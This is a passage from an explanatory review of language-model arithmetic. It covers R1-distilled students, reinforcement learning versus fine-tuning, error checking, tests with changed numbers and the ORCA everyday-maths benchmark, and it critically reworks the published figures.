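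The token limit can reverse the result. At maximal effort, GPT-5 used thousands of tokens to work out long products, so a limit of 1,024 would have stopped it before it finished most of them. Long products need that much working for a correct answer, whereas on a three-digit sum the extra tokens mostly go to rechecking a total that was already right.

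## Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

Phi-4-reasoning learned to write long working by imitating o3-mini. DeepSeek used the same method, distillation, to make six smaller models that imitate its own reasoning model, R1. They have 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, against R1's 671 billion, so they are much cheaper to run. Each also has a standard counterpart with the same origin, so the two can be compared to see how distillation affects calculation.

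### How DeepSeek made the students

The smaller models, called students, learned from the same solutions that DeepSeek had used to fine-tune R1, so their teacher, the stronger model that wrote the solutions, was strictly an earlier version of R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this earlier version wrote several solutions to each question, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones, using V3 to judge answers that a program could not compare with the reference. DeepSeek also discarded solutions that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because they were hard to read.

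The finished collection had 804,745 examples, averaging 5,355 tokens each. Of these, 395,285 were mathematics problems, which averaged 6,094 tokens and made up just over half of all tokens. Another 211,129 involved programming, and 177,812 were general requests such as writing or factual questions.

DeepSeek trained each student for two or three passes through the collection, in batches of 64 examples, for a total of 25,000 to 38,000 parameter updates. Each update made the teacher's next token slightly more probable, whether that token was a digit, a word or the start of a check. DeepSeek did not follow this with reinforcement learning, although it thought that could improve the students substantially.

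A distilled student gets no feedback on its own calculations, unlike a model trained with reinforcement learning. It may also learn to take steps that are too big for it. If the teacher can multiply 47 by 86 in a single step and write 4,042, the student learns to do the same, even if it could only get the right answer by first writing the partial products, 282 and 3,760. How often this happens with the R1 students is unknown.

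| Student | Starting model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, vote over 64 attempts | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 52.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 83.3% | 92.8% |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4% | 80.0% | 89.1% |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 80.0% | 93.9% |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 83.3% | 94.3% |
| Llama 70B | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70.0% | 86.7% | 94.5% |

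Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o on both tests. The voting results matter more for reliability. The 7B student solved 55.5% of the AIME problems on a single attempt, but its most common answer over 64 attempts was right for 83.3% of them. Voting raised GPT-4o's score by only about four points. The small students can evidently reach many right answers that they miss on a given attempt.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

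DeepSeek also tried training a small model without a teacher, applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps. If each step used 512 attempts, as DeepSeek's settings specify, the model wrote over five million solutions in training. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 91.6% on MATH-500, while the model distilled from R1 using the same base scored 72.6% and 94.3%. Distillation also took less compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

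DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on still smaller models failed. A 7B model and a 16B model wrote longer and longer answers but tended to repeat themselves, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. The method worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. The trained version solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose that base model because Alibaba had released it before o1 existed, so its training text could not have included the working of reasoning models.

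*SLAT* (Yao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting point of the distilled 7B student. Reinforcement learning raised the base model's score on AIME 2024 from 10.7% to 33.8%, and on MATH-500 from 42.8% to 82.2%. The distilled student scored much higher, at 55.5% and 92.8%, though DeepSeek measured those scores under slightly different settings.

Across five mathematics tests, the distilled student also wrote longer answers, averaging 8,404 tokens, compared with 1,054 for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 1,486 for the untrained base. Writing more may therefore explain some of the distilled student's lead, but it can't explain the gain from reinforcement learning, which made answers shorter.

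### Seven groups of models on 27 subtasks

None of these scores isolates calculation, and DeepSeek compared its students mainly with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not with their standard counterparts. In February 2025, Zhao, Liu and colleagues at the telecommunications company China Unicom compared the students with those counterparts in *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models*. They tested seven groups of models, each with a standard model, its reasoning-trained version and a compressed copy of that version. Six groups contained the R1 students, and the seventh contained V3 and R1. The test, A-Eval-2.0, has 678 questions, mostly in Chinese, across 27 subtasks such as event extraction and code generation.

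Distillation helped most on the Complex Mathematical Computation subtask, with an average improvement of 62.86%. This must be a relative gain, not points, because Zhao and colleagues report elsewhere that one model's overall score rose by 212.47%, which is impossible in points on a scale from 0 to 100. A relative gain of 62.86% would raise a score of 40 to about 65, or a score of 55 to about 90.

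An average of relative gains can depend heavily on the weakest models, because a few points are a large proportion of a low score. If the figure averages the six students' separate gains, and the four larger students each improved by 10%, the two smallest would have to improve by nearly 170% each to produce it. Gains that large are plausible, since the 1.5B student gained 212.47% overall.

Zhao and colleagues also give no sample questions from the subtask, so it is unclear how much of it is calculation. With 678 questions in 27 subtasks, it probably contains about 25 questions. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored each reply from 0 to 100, given the question and the reference answer. Such a grader can give partial credit to an answer that is nearly right or has sensible working, so the score is not the share of answers that are exactly right. A distilled model could score higher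 by setting out problems better without calculating more accurately.

Zhao and colleagues show the subtask results for individual models only in charts, so the average can't establish a gain at every size. They do grade each model in broader categories, and logical reasoning is the one where a mathematical subtask most naturally belongs:

| Group | Standard model | Distilled student | Compressed student |
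|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | below 60 | below 60 | below 60 |
| Qwen 7B | below 60 | 60–75 | 60–75 |
| Llama 8B | below 60 | 60–75 | below 60 |
| Qwen 14B | 60–75 | 80–85 | 60–75 |
| Qwen 32B | 75–80 | 80–85 | 80–85 |
| Llama 70B | 75–80 | 80–85 | 80–85 |

Every distilled model of 7B or larger moved into a higher band. The smallest stayed in the lowest band, though it may have improved within it. When compressed to about four bits per parameter to save memory, the 8B and 14B models fell back to the band of their standard counterparts. People who run these models on their own computers often use compressed copies, so they may see a smaller gain than the headline figure.

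### What else could explain the gain

The two smallest Qwen students started from models that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, so their high scores on mathematics tests can't be credited to distillation alone. For instance, the 7B student beat the slightly larger Llama 8B student on the AIME, but the Llama student started from Llama 3.1 8B, which had no such specialisation.

Comparing a student with the standard model from the same mathematical base removes this problem, but Zhao and colleagues note that the standard mathematics models did poorly on general tasks. They think the distillation data repaired that weakness, so some of the improvement could come from better understanding of ordinary requests in Chinese. The other Qwen and Llama students gained much less overall, 1.63% and 2.65% on average, though their logical reasoning improved by 9.50% and 19.92%.

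A better test would give a distilled model and its standard counterpart the same long sums and products, let both write out their working, and count only exact answers. No study from 2026 appears to have done this. The exact-match results for long numbers in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* come from eight larger models, none distilled from R1. The evidence that distillation improves multi-digit arithmetic is indirect.

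### Long working on easy questions

The students also write long responses to easy questions. When Yao and colleagues asked the 7B student for the sum of 2 and 3, it wrote that it would use basic addition principles, got 5, and then checked the result by adding 3 and 2, citing the commutative property. It then repeated the whole calculation for the user in four numbered steps. R1 itself tends to use fewer than 100 tokens on a question like 1 + 1.

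Rechecking does no harm in that example, but another example suggests that it may not catch calculation errors. The student had to work out how many pizzas with two different toppings can be ordered from a choice of eight. It used the formula for combinations, which reduces to 8 × 7 / 2 = 28. It then checked the answer by counting the choices for each topping, and again by counting pairs, but both checks also multiplied 8 by 7 and halved the result. They could have exposed a misunderstanding of the problem, but a model that miscalculated 8 × 7 as 54 could have repeated the error in both checks.

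Yao and colleagues showed that much of this text was unnecessary. They gave the student further reinforcement learning with a penalty for predictable passages. The method slides a window of seven tokens along the working of each correct solution and subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every window whose tokens had a joint probability of at least 90%. The average length of the student's solutions fell from 8,404 to 4,176 tokens, and the resulting model had the best average accuracy in the comparison, 66.4%. Zhao and colleagues found that reasoning training could lower scores on the simplest questions in their test, as it did for Phi-4.

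### Spotting a wrong sum

A distilled model can imitate the wording of a check without being able to tell a right sum from a wrong one. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, tested this ability in four small instruction-tuned models, none of them distilled from R1. They wrote short word problems in which two single-digit numbers add up to a two-digit total, and planted an error in some of the solutions. A solution might state that 5 + 8 = 16, or calculate 13 correctly and then conclude that Jane has 16 apples. The models had to judge whether each solution was valid.

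Each flawed solution had a matching correct one, and a model got a pair right only if it judged both solutions correctly. When the error was in the sum itself, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 60.5% of the pairs right, Llama 3.2 3B 87.7%, Phi-3-mini 89.5% and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 99.0%. The sums are very easy, so the lower scores are poor.

Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the weakness to the order of computation inside the models. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each building on the output of the one before. In all four models, the result of the addition was computed mainly in the higher layers, while the judgement about validity formed in the middle ones, before the result was fully available. The judgement relied on components that compare whether the numbers in the text match. They can catch a 13 followed by a 16, but would tend to miss the error in a solution that gives 16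 both times. When the researchers fed activity from the higher layers back into the lower ones, the models became much better at finding errors.

This gap need not carry over to a model that writes out its checks. If the model works out 5 + 8 again in writing, it uses its higher layers to produce 13, which it can then compare with the 16 it wrote earlier. The gap also varies among small models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was nearly perfect, is the standard counterpart of the smallest R1 student, so that student's base can evidently support simple checking.

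*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports results for two larger students on a harder task, finding the first wrong step in someone else's working. In multi-step arithmetic, the 32B student located 89.4% of the mistakes and the 70B student 78.3%, compared with 44.0% for the much older GPT-4. The paper does not include the students' standard counterparts, but it does include two versions of Qwen3-30B. The thinking version located 76.4% of the mistakes and the instruction-tuned version 76.0%, so in this pair reasoning training made almost no difference to finding arithmetic mistakes. On a word-sorting task, the same two models scored 50.8% and 2.8%.

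### Errors planted in the working

Finding a mistake on request is easier than noticing one unprompted in the middle of a calculation. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested whether 13 models could do the second, using 100 grade-school word problems for each kind of disturbance. They gave each model the first steps of a solution and asked it to finish. In one version, one of the steps had a wrong result, such as 9 × 4 = 15.

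None of the 13 models was distilled from R1. The two smallest, with three and four billion parameters, lost 58 and 56 percentage points of accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Ministral 8B and GPT-4o mini lost between 25 and 35 points, and the other eight lost at most 8. In one of these failures, GPT-4o mini was given a solution that claimed 42 + 14 = 54, halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash called a similar error in another problem a typo and recalculated.

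Dividing a model's accuracy with the error by its accuracy without it gives a rough estimate of how often it catches a mistake, assuming that an uncaught mistake always spoils the answer. With this estimate, one can redo the earlier calculation for 100 steps with a 0.5% error rate, where a model that never checks gets everything right about 61% of the time:

| Model | Accuracy without the error | Accuracy with the error | Estimated share caught | Chance that 100 steps are all right |
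|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% | 28% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% | 41% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 96% | 61% | 64% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% | 74% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% | 93% | 97% |

The last column is probably optimistic, because a model may find its own errors harder to notice than planted ones. Whatever caused an error can also produce the same wrong figure when the model checks its work.

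Von Recum and colleagues tested models distilled from R1, along with other reasoning models. They took 600 competition problems that all nine of their models had solved, cut off each model's own reasoning at a chosen point, and inserted a disturbance such as a faulty step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued from there eight times, and passed if at least five continuations reached the right answer. Most models nearly always passed, and the 1.5B distilled model did worst.

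Comparing the two experiments gives one of the best available hints that distillation passes on real checking. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 96% to 61% with a planted error, while the R1 student built on the same base passed 94.0% of the time when von Recum and colleagues disturbed its working 30% of the way through. However, the tests differ in too many ways to subtract one figure from the other, and the second test's passing standard was lenient. If each continuation had only an 80% chance of success, about 94% of problems would still pass.

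Some of the planted errors may not have been errors. A language model wrote the faulty steps, and the paper's example of one correctly restates a condition of the problem, that putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times that number. The false facts were more convincing as errors, and the 14B student rejected one of them with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" before returning to the actual condition.

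Phrases like that seem to help. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the working so far, expressions of doubt fell from about 15% of sentences to 7%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other disturbance. But on logic problems, adding just "Wait" straight after a faulty step raised the pass rate by less than one percentage point on average, although most models had little room for improvement. When the disturbance was instead the start of an unrelated train of thought, adding "Wait" raised the pass rate by up to about 20 points.

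A passage of irrelevant text lengthened the smallest student's working by 665%, compared with 54% to 159% for the larger students. Continuing from better working helped it little. It passed 65.3% of the time when continuing from its own disturbed working and 67.1% when continuing from that of QwQ-32B, a much stronger reasoning model from Alibaba. QwQ-32B passed 97.1% of the time when continuing from the small student's disturbed working.

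## The same problem with different numbers

A reliable model should still get a problem right when only its numbers change. Two studies tested this by changing the numbers in published word problems.

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. In one of them, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. The solution is 48 / 2 = 24, then 48 + 24 = 72. If 48 becomes 30 and "half" becomes "a fifth", the same two operations give 30 / 5 = 6 and 30 + 6 = 36. A model that only remembers 72 gets the new version wrong, even though it should be just as easy for a model that worked out the original.

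If we change 48 to 4,862,316 and keep "half", the same operations give 2,431,158 and then 7,293,474, but the model has far more digits to get right.

### New values, still small

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automatically generated variants with small numbers, including the one in which Natalia sells 36 clips. A language model, GPT-OSS 120B, first wrote each problem as a formula, and a program checked that the formula gave the published answer. For the original Natalia problem, the formula was total = a + a/b, with a = 48 and b = 2. The model then noted which values could change and within what limits, proposed new ones, and marked the exact words to replace. The program made the replacements and computed the new answer from the formula.

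The replacements are easy to get wrong. If the new text had Natalia selling 5 clips in May instead of a fifth as many, the answer would be 35, not 36. Another problem gives the capacity of a chair twice, and changing only one mention would make the text contradict the answer. A final automatic check removed doubtful variants.

Barker and colleagues started from problems that GPT-OSS had solved in GSM8K and in MAWPS and MultiArith, two collections of shorter, more uniform problems. They gave the variants to GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma 4 31B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which must be the distilled Llama student, judging by its size.

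| Model | GSM8K, originals | GSM8K, variants | MAWPS, originals | MAWPS, variants | MultiArith, originals | MultiArith, variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 94.5% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 95.9% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 100% |

The variants in the table come only from problems that GPT-OSS solved and the program could rewrite, so they don't cover the same set of problems as the originals. This is why every model did better on the variants in MAWPS and MultiArith. New values evidently caused little trouble in short, regular problems.

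For GSM8K, Barker and colleagues report falls of 25.8 points for Gemma 4, 19.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.2 for GPT-OSS. They measure each fall from 100% because GPT-OSS had solved all 1,885 original problems, but the other two models had not. The overall scores of Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-R1 imply that they had solved 80–86% and 82–88% of those problems, respectively. Measured from these baselines, Gemma 4 fell by 6 to 12 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 1 to 7.

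Those smaller falls may be underestimates. Only 732 of the 1,885 problems produced usable variants, and they were probably the easier ones, since all three models spent less than half as long on each variant as on each original. GPT-OSS's fall is probably overstated. Choosing problems that a model solved once lets in some that it solved by luck, and it would have missed some of those in a second run on the original numbers too.

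The study doesn't show whether reasoning models lose less accuracy than standard ones when the numbers change. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1 are both reasoning models, and Gemma 4 took more than two minutes per original GSM8K problem, so it was probably writing out long working as well. Barker and colleagues also warn that long answers may have been cut short or misread, and these would be counted as errors.

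### Numbers in the millions

Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 GSM8K problems with one- and two-digit numbers and no division, and generated 50 variants of each problem at each of six levels of number size. Level 1 keeps the number of digits the same. Level 2 uses numbers from 100 to 1,000, and each later level raises the range tenfold, up to 1 million to 10 million at level 6. In one original problem, Judy teaches 5 dance classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday; at level 6 she teaches 3,124,213 and 7,832,129. When a solution multiplies two quantities, the variants enlarge only one of them.

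Nine standard models, prompted to think step by step, answered all 5,000 problems at each level. When an answer was wrong, GPT-4o rewrote the model's reasoning as a program, which redid the arithmetic. If the program gave the right answer, the model had miscalculated or miscopied a number. Otherwise the error was logical. Shrestha and colleagues checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

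| Model | Logical errors, level 1 | Logical errors, level 6 | Calculation or copying errors, level 1 | Calculation or copying errors, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3% | 38.5% | 3.6% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5% | 19.4% | 1.9% | 68.8% |
| WizardMath 7B | 8.1% | 19.1% | 4.1% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 38.6% |
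| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 5.2% |

Longer numbers should lead to more calculation errors. The rise in logical errors is more surprising, because the plan for solving a problem doesn't depend on the size of its numbers. Logical errors rose in every standard model except GPT-4o, and most of the rise came by level 3, where numbers have four digits. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that models are unfamiliar with large numbers in this kind of word problem. About 95% of the numbers in GSM8K are below 1,000, and beyond some size all numbers may be equally unfamiliar to a model.

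Given many attempts, the model could usually still find the right plan. In a single attempt, Gemma 2 2B found it for 74 of 100 problems at level 1 and 59 at level 6. With 48 attempts, it found the plan at least once for 92 at level 1 and 94 at level 6. The gap between the two levels was also at most two problems for the three other small models that Shrestha and colleagues sampled this way. This measure is a form of pass@k that ignores the arithmetic, and it overstates how often someone who asks once would get the right plan.

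The story around a calculation also seems to affect whether models get it right. Shrestha and colleagues took the calculations that models had got wrong inside word problems at the two lowest levels and asked for them on their own. The models then got many of them right. However, the retest included only calculations that had gone wrong, so some improvement was bound to appear even if the story had no effect.

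They also gave 100 problems per level to a reasoning model, o3-mini. At levels 4 to 6 it made calculation or copying errors in 1% of its answers, against 4.7% for GPT-4o. The difference is too large to be chance, and since GPT-4o also wrote out its steps, writing out steps can't by itself explain o3-mini's advantage. But OpenAI built the two models differently in ways it hasn't published. o3-mini wrote more as the numbers grew, from 288 tokens per answer at level 1 to 580 at level 6.

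### Letters in place of digits

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) kept the sums but replaced the digits 0 to 9 with ten letters, so that u stands for 0, d for 1, a for 2 and so on. The prompt listed the sum of every pair of letters, described the method of adding in columns, and gave two worked examples. In one of them, dcce + dae stands for 1996 + 126. The rightmost column is e + e, for which the list gives da, so the model should write a and carry d. Adding the other three columns gives adaa, which is 2122.

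The summary of the study gives accuracy with letters as 7.5% or less. That is the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard model that got 99.8% with ordinary digits, but the full results include several higher scores:

| Model | Ordinary digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (standard) | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o (standard) | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (standard) | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking (reasoning) | 99.2% | 56.0% |
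| Llama 3.3 70B (standard) | 79.6% | 4.0% |
| R1 student built on Llama 3.3 70B | 74.2% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (standard) | 43.3% | 0.6% |
| R1 student built on Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2% | 11.0% |

Both R1 students did much better with letters than the standard models with the same origin. The two pairs are also a rare direct test of distillation on long sums, because every model could write out its steps and only exact answers counted. With ordinary digits, the 8B student scored about 10 points higher than its standard counterpart, while the 70B student scored about 5 points lower. Something other than arithmetic may have lowered the reasoning models' scores, since o1-preview, an early version of o1, got only 74.3%.

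Yan and colleagues conclude that models add by matching familiar patterns rather than by following a rule. The low scores alone don't prove this, because the sums have up to 20 digits and one wrong column makes the whole answer wrong. A model that followed the rule but misread the list in one column out of five would get only about 7% of 12-digit sums right (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07).

One set of results for Qwen2.5-7B looks very much like what a constant error rate per column would produce. With letters, the model got 55% of sums right at one to three digits, 24% at four to six, 9% at seven to nine and 4% at ten to twelve. A model that got each column right three times in four would score 56%, 24%, 10% and 4% at two, five, eight and eleven digits. But a second set of results for the same model in the same study doesn't fit this account. Its scores are far lower, at 29% for one to three digits and 0.07%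 for four to six.

Reversing the order of the numbers, as the study did, adds little evidence beyond the model's accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B solved A + B but failed on B + A in 7,442 of 50,000 pairs, or about 15%. The model got 83% of sums right, so if its mistakes were unrelated, this would happen in 0.83 × 0.17 = 14% of pairs.

A test that exchanged the meanings of digits, such as 0 for 1, gives better evidence for the pattern-matching view. Qwen2.5-7B got 1.3% of the shortest sums right in this test, compared with 55% when letters replaced the digits. The procedure is the same in both cases, so sums learned in training most likely interfere with the new ones. Overall, the models seem to have some grasp of column addition, but they do it far better when digits have their usual meanings.

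### Training on some numbers and testing on others

Training experiments can in principle show which method produces skills that carry over, because the researchers choose what the model sees. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary sums. Supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy on such sums from 83.0% to 97.2%, and preference tuning on pairs of right and wrong answers raised it to 95.3%. On sums written with letters, the fine-tuned model got 0.0% and the preference-tuned model 0.4%, against 0.6% before training. Neither method transferred to letters, although Yan and colleagues credit preference tuning, which they describe as reinforcement learning, with better transfer.

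*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case for reinforcement learning. It used a card game in which a model must combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. If the cards are a jack, 2, 4 and 6, and the jack counts as 10, then 10 + 6 + 4 × 2 works. If the jack counts as 11, that expression gives 25, so the model needs another, such as 11 × 2 + 6 − 4.

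Chu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with every face card worth 10, then tested it with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13. Before this training, the model solved 11.5% of the test games. Reinforcement learning raised that to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning with the same amount of compute lowered it to 3.4%. The gain from reinforcement learning depended on a checker that flagged wrong expressions and let the model try again. When the model had only one attempt, the gain was only about half a percentage point.

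Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trace the failure of supervised training to its examples, which always gave face cards the same value and showed only the final expression. A Llama model trained on them kept counting face cards as 10 whatever the prompt specified. Lin and colleagues added worked solutions and, in one version, varied the card values. They then tested games that contained at least one number from 14 to 19, none of which appeared in training. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

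| Training | Games like those in training | With a number from 14 to 19 | With five cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final expressions only | 61% | 2% | 0% |
| Worked solutions | 95% | 80% | 26% |
| Worked solutions, varied card values | 96% | 84% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning | 93% | 69% | 22% |

Worked solutions mattered far more than the choice between the two kinds of training. Results were similar for a Llama 3.1 8B model, except that reinforcement learning scored higher with five cards, at 37% against 23%.

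This is the closest thing to a fair comparison, but each group's training drew on the other method. The supervised models learned from worked solutions written by a model that had already been through reinforcement learning on the same game. The reinforcement-learning group began with a short round of training on worked solutions, because without it the models rarely earned a reward. The game also tests the search for an expression more than calculation, since even 19 × 2 is an easy product. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) examines how the source and amount of worked solutions affect the comparison, but it looks at transfer from mathematics to general reasoning, not to new numbers.

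### From short calculations to long ones

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) study a task closer to plain calculation in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. They used reinforcement learning to teach two small Qwen models to multiply two numbers of equal length, rewarding only exact answers. They trained each model on products of one length for 1,000 steps, then tested it on 200 products of each of several lengths.

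Qwen2.5-1.5B exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it trained to multiply three- or four-digit numbers, and the skill carried over to neighbouring lengths. When it trained on five-digit numbers, it never got a product right. The larger Qwen3-4B learned from four-, five- and six-digit numbers, and its skill carried over to numbers of up to nine digits, beyond which accuracy dropped sharply.

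The failure at five digits has a simple explanation. As in DeepSeek's training of R1, a question that every attempt gets wrong provides no training signal. In an idealised version of the problem, Huang and colleagues show that the strength of the training signal is proportional to

Δᴸ(1 − Δ)

where L is the number of steps and Δ measures how much more probable the right next step is than a wrong one. At Δ = 0.9, a 45-step problem gives a signal about 68 times weaker than a 5-step problem. The factor 1 − Δ means that the signal also fades once a model has mastered the steps.

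Training on a mix of lengths can overcome the obstacle, because success on shorter products makes the steps of longer ones more reliable. The model learned the lengths in order of difficulty when they were close together, such as 4, 6 and 10 digits, but its accuracy on the longest stayed at zero when they were far apart, such as 4, 10 and 18 digits.

Worked solutions avoid the problem in theory, since they give feedback on every step, and Huang and colleagues prove that supervised training can learn sequences so long that reinforcement learning cannot start to learn them. But their multiplication experiments include no model trained on worked solutions. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the two methods fairly on longer calculations. A fair comparison would train one base model by each method on the same short products, use worked solutions produced without reinforcement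 learning, and test both versions on products longer than any in training.

Reinforcement learning can also help by getting a model to use a method it already has. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained small networks to tell whether a string of 50 binary digits had an odd or even number of ones. A quarter of the examples worked through the string digit by digit, and the rest gave only the answer. Afterwards, the networks usually answered at once and were right half the time, no better than guessing. A brief round of reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 100%, and the answers grew from one token to 50. The long answers had been right far more often than the short ones, so the reward favoured them. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same effect in small networks that learned multiplication. A reasoning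 model may therefore calculate better without having learned any new arithmetic, but these results don't show whether its method extends to longer numbers.

Written steps seem necessary for models to handle numbers longer than those in training, but they don't guarantee it. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that models trained to add without written steps, or without an external memory they could read and write, could add numbers little or no longer than those in training. According to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), earlier work used specially formatted numbers to get transformers, the type of network behind language models, to handle numbers two to three times as long as those in training, with high but imperfect accuracy.

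Much simpler networks can handle much longer numbers. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trained small controllers on step-by-step traces of sums with at most three digits and products with at most five. Several then added 5,000-digit numbers and multiplied 1,000-digit numbers, the longest tested, although success varied with the training schedule. These controllers can only do arithmetic, but they show that a network that has learned a rule exactly can apply it to numbers far longer than those it trained on, whereas Qwen3-4B failed soon after nine digits.

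## Everyday, clinical and time-series calculations

People who ask a chatbot to calculate are usually working with a loan, a dose or a column of yearly figures, and the numbers seldom have more than ten digits. But the model must choose a formula and pick the right inputs from a sentence before it calculates.

### Five hundred everyday problems

Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025), in *The ORCA Benchmark*, put 500 such questions to five chat systems in October 2025. The questions range from finance and health to physics, and the researchers left out the most trivial ones. Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, whose online calculators supplied the reference answers. According to the company's *The ORCA Benchmark Evaluates How Well AIs Deal with Everyday Math*, they used the free versions of the chat systems through the public interfaces.

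An answer counted as right only if, once rounded, it matched the figure that the calculator displays.

| System | All 500 questions | Mathematics and conversions (147) | Finance (43) | Physics (128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% | 83.0% | 76.7% | 43.0% |
| Grok 4 | 62.8% | 76.9% | 76.7% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.0% | 74.1% | 48.8% | 31.3% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 49.4% | 66.7% | 44.2% | 34.4% |
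| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 59.9% | 41.9% | 26.6% |

Herambourg and colleagues attributed 34.7% of the errors to rounding or precision, 33.4% to calculation, 13.4% to a wrong formula and 11.8% to a wrong assumption. Slips were more common than misunderstandings, as in Zhang and Graf's step labels.

The five systems answered about 54% of the questions correctly on average. Counting every answer labelled as a rounding error as correct would raise that average to about 70%. About 15% of all answers were wrong because of calculation errors.

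### How a right method gives a wrong balance

One question asks for the balance after 18 months on a deposit of $50,000 at 5% a year, compounded weekly. The method is simple. The weekly rate is 0.05 / 52, there are 78 weeks, and the balance is

50,000 × (1 + 0.05/52)⁷⁸ = 50,000 × 1.07784531… = $53,892.27

Gemini and Grok got this figure. ChatGPT-5 answered $53,908.65, Claude $53,906.50 and DeepSeek $53,890.45. Dividing each wrong answer by the $50,000 deposit gives exactly 1.078173, 1.07813 and 1.077809, so the three systems probably worked out a growth factor to at most six decimals and multiplied it by the deposit correctly. Their mistake was in raising 1.00096… to the 78th power, which takes many multiplications of long decimals.

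Early rounding can cause similar errors even when the arithmetic is correct. The weekly rate is 0.000961538…, and the 78th power magnifies any rounding error in it. Rounding the rate to 0.00096 gives a balance $6.46 too low. Rounding it to 0.0009615 gives $53,892.10, which is still wrong by ORCA's standard. The answer is right to the cent only when the rate is carried to 0.00096154. A system that calculates the power perfectly but rounds the growth factor to 1.077845 gets $53,892.25 and also fails.

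ChatGPT-5's error is about 0.03% of the balance, which is small enough for a rough estimate but too large for a bank statement. Some of the other rounding errors in ORCA matter even less. For a woman who is 5 feet 3 inches tall and weighs 180 pounds, Gemini calculated a body mass index of 31.874 but reported 31.8 instead of 31.9.

### Problems in the answer key and the error labels

Some of ORCA's questions have more than one defensible answer. One describes a 35-year-old who has $40,000, saves $500 a month until 67 and earns 7% a year, compounded annually. The reference answer is $1,009,919.76 and Grok's was $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues blame a miscalculated power of 1.07, but the error they describe accounts for only about $48 of the $46,292 gap. Grok's total is exactly right if each year's $6,000 is deposited at the start of the year. The reference answer assumes it is deposited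 at the end, and the question doesn't specify which.

In another example, the paper's diagnosis doesn't explain the error. The question asks for the chance of matching five of six balls drawn from 76, which is 1 in 520,521. ChatGPT-5 answered 1 in 401,397, and the paper attributes this to a wrong count of the possible draws, 2,265,690,666. That count would give about 1 in 5.4 million. ChatGPT-5's answer was wrong, but two doubtful diagnoses among the few published examples suggest that the error shares are approximate.

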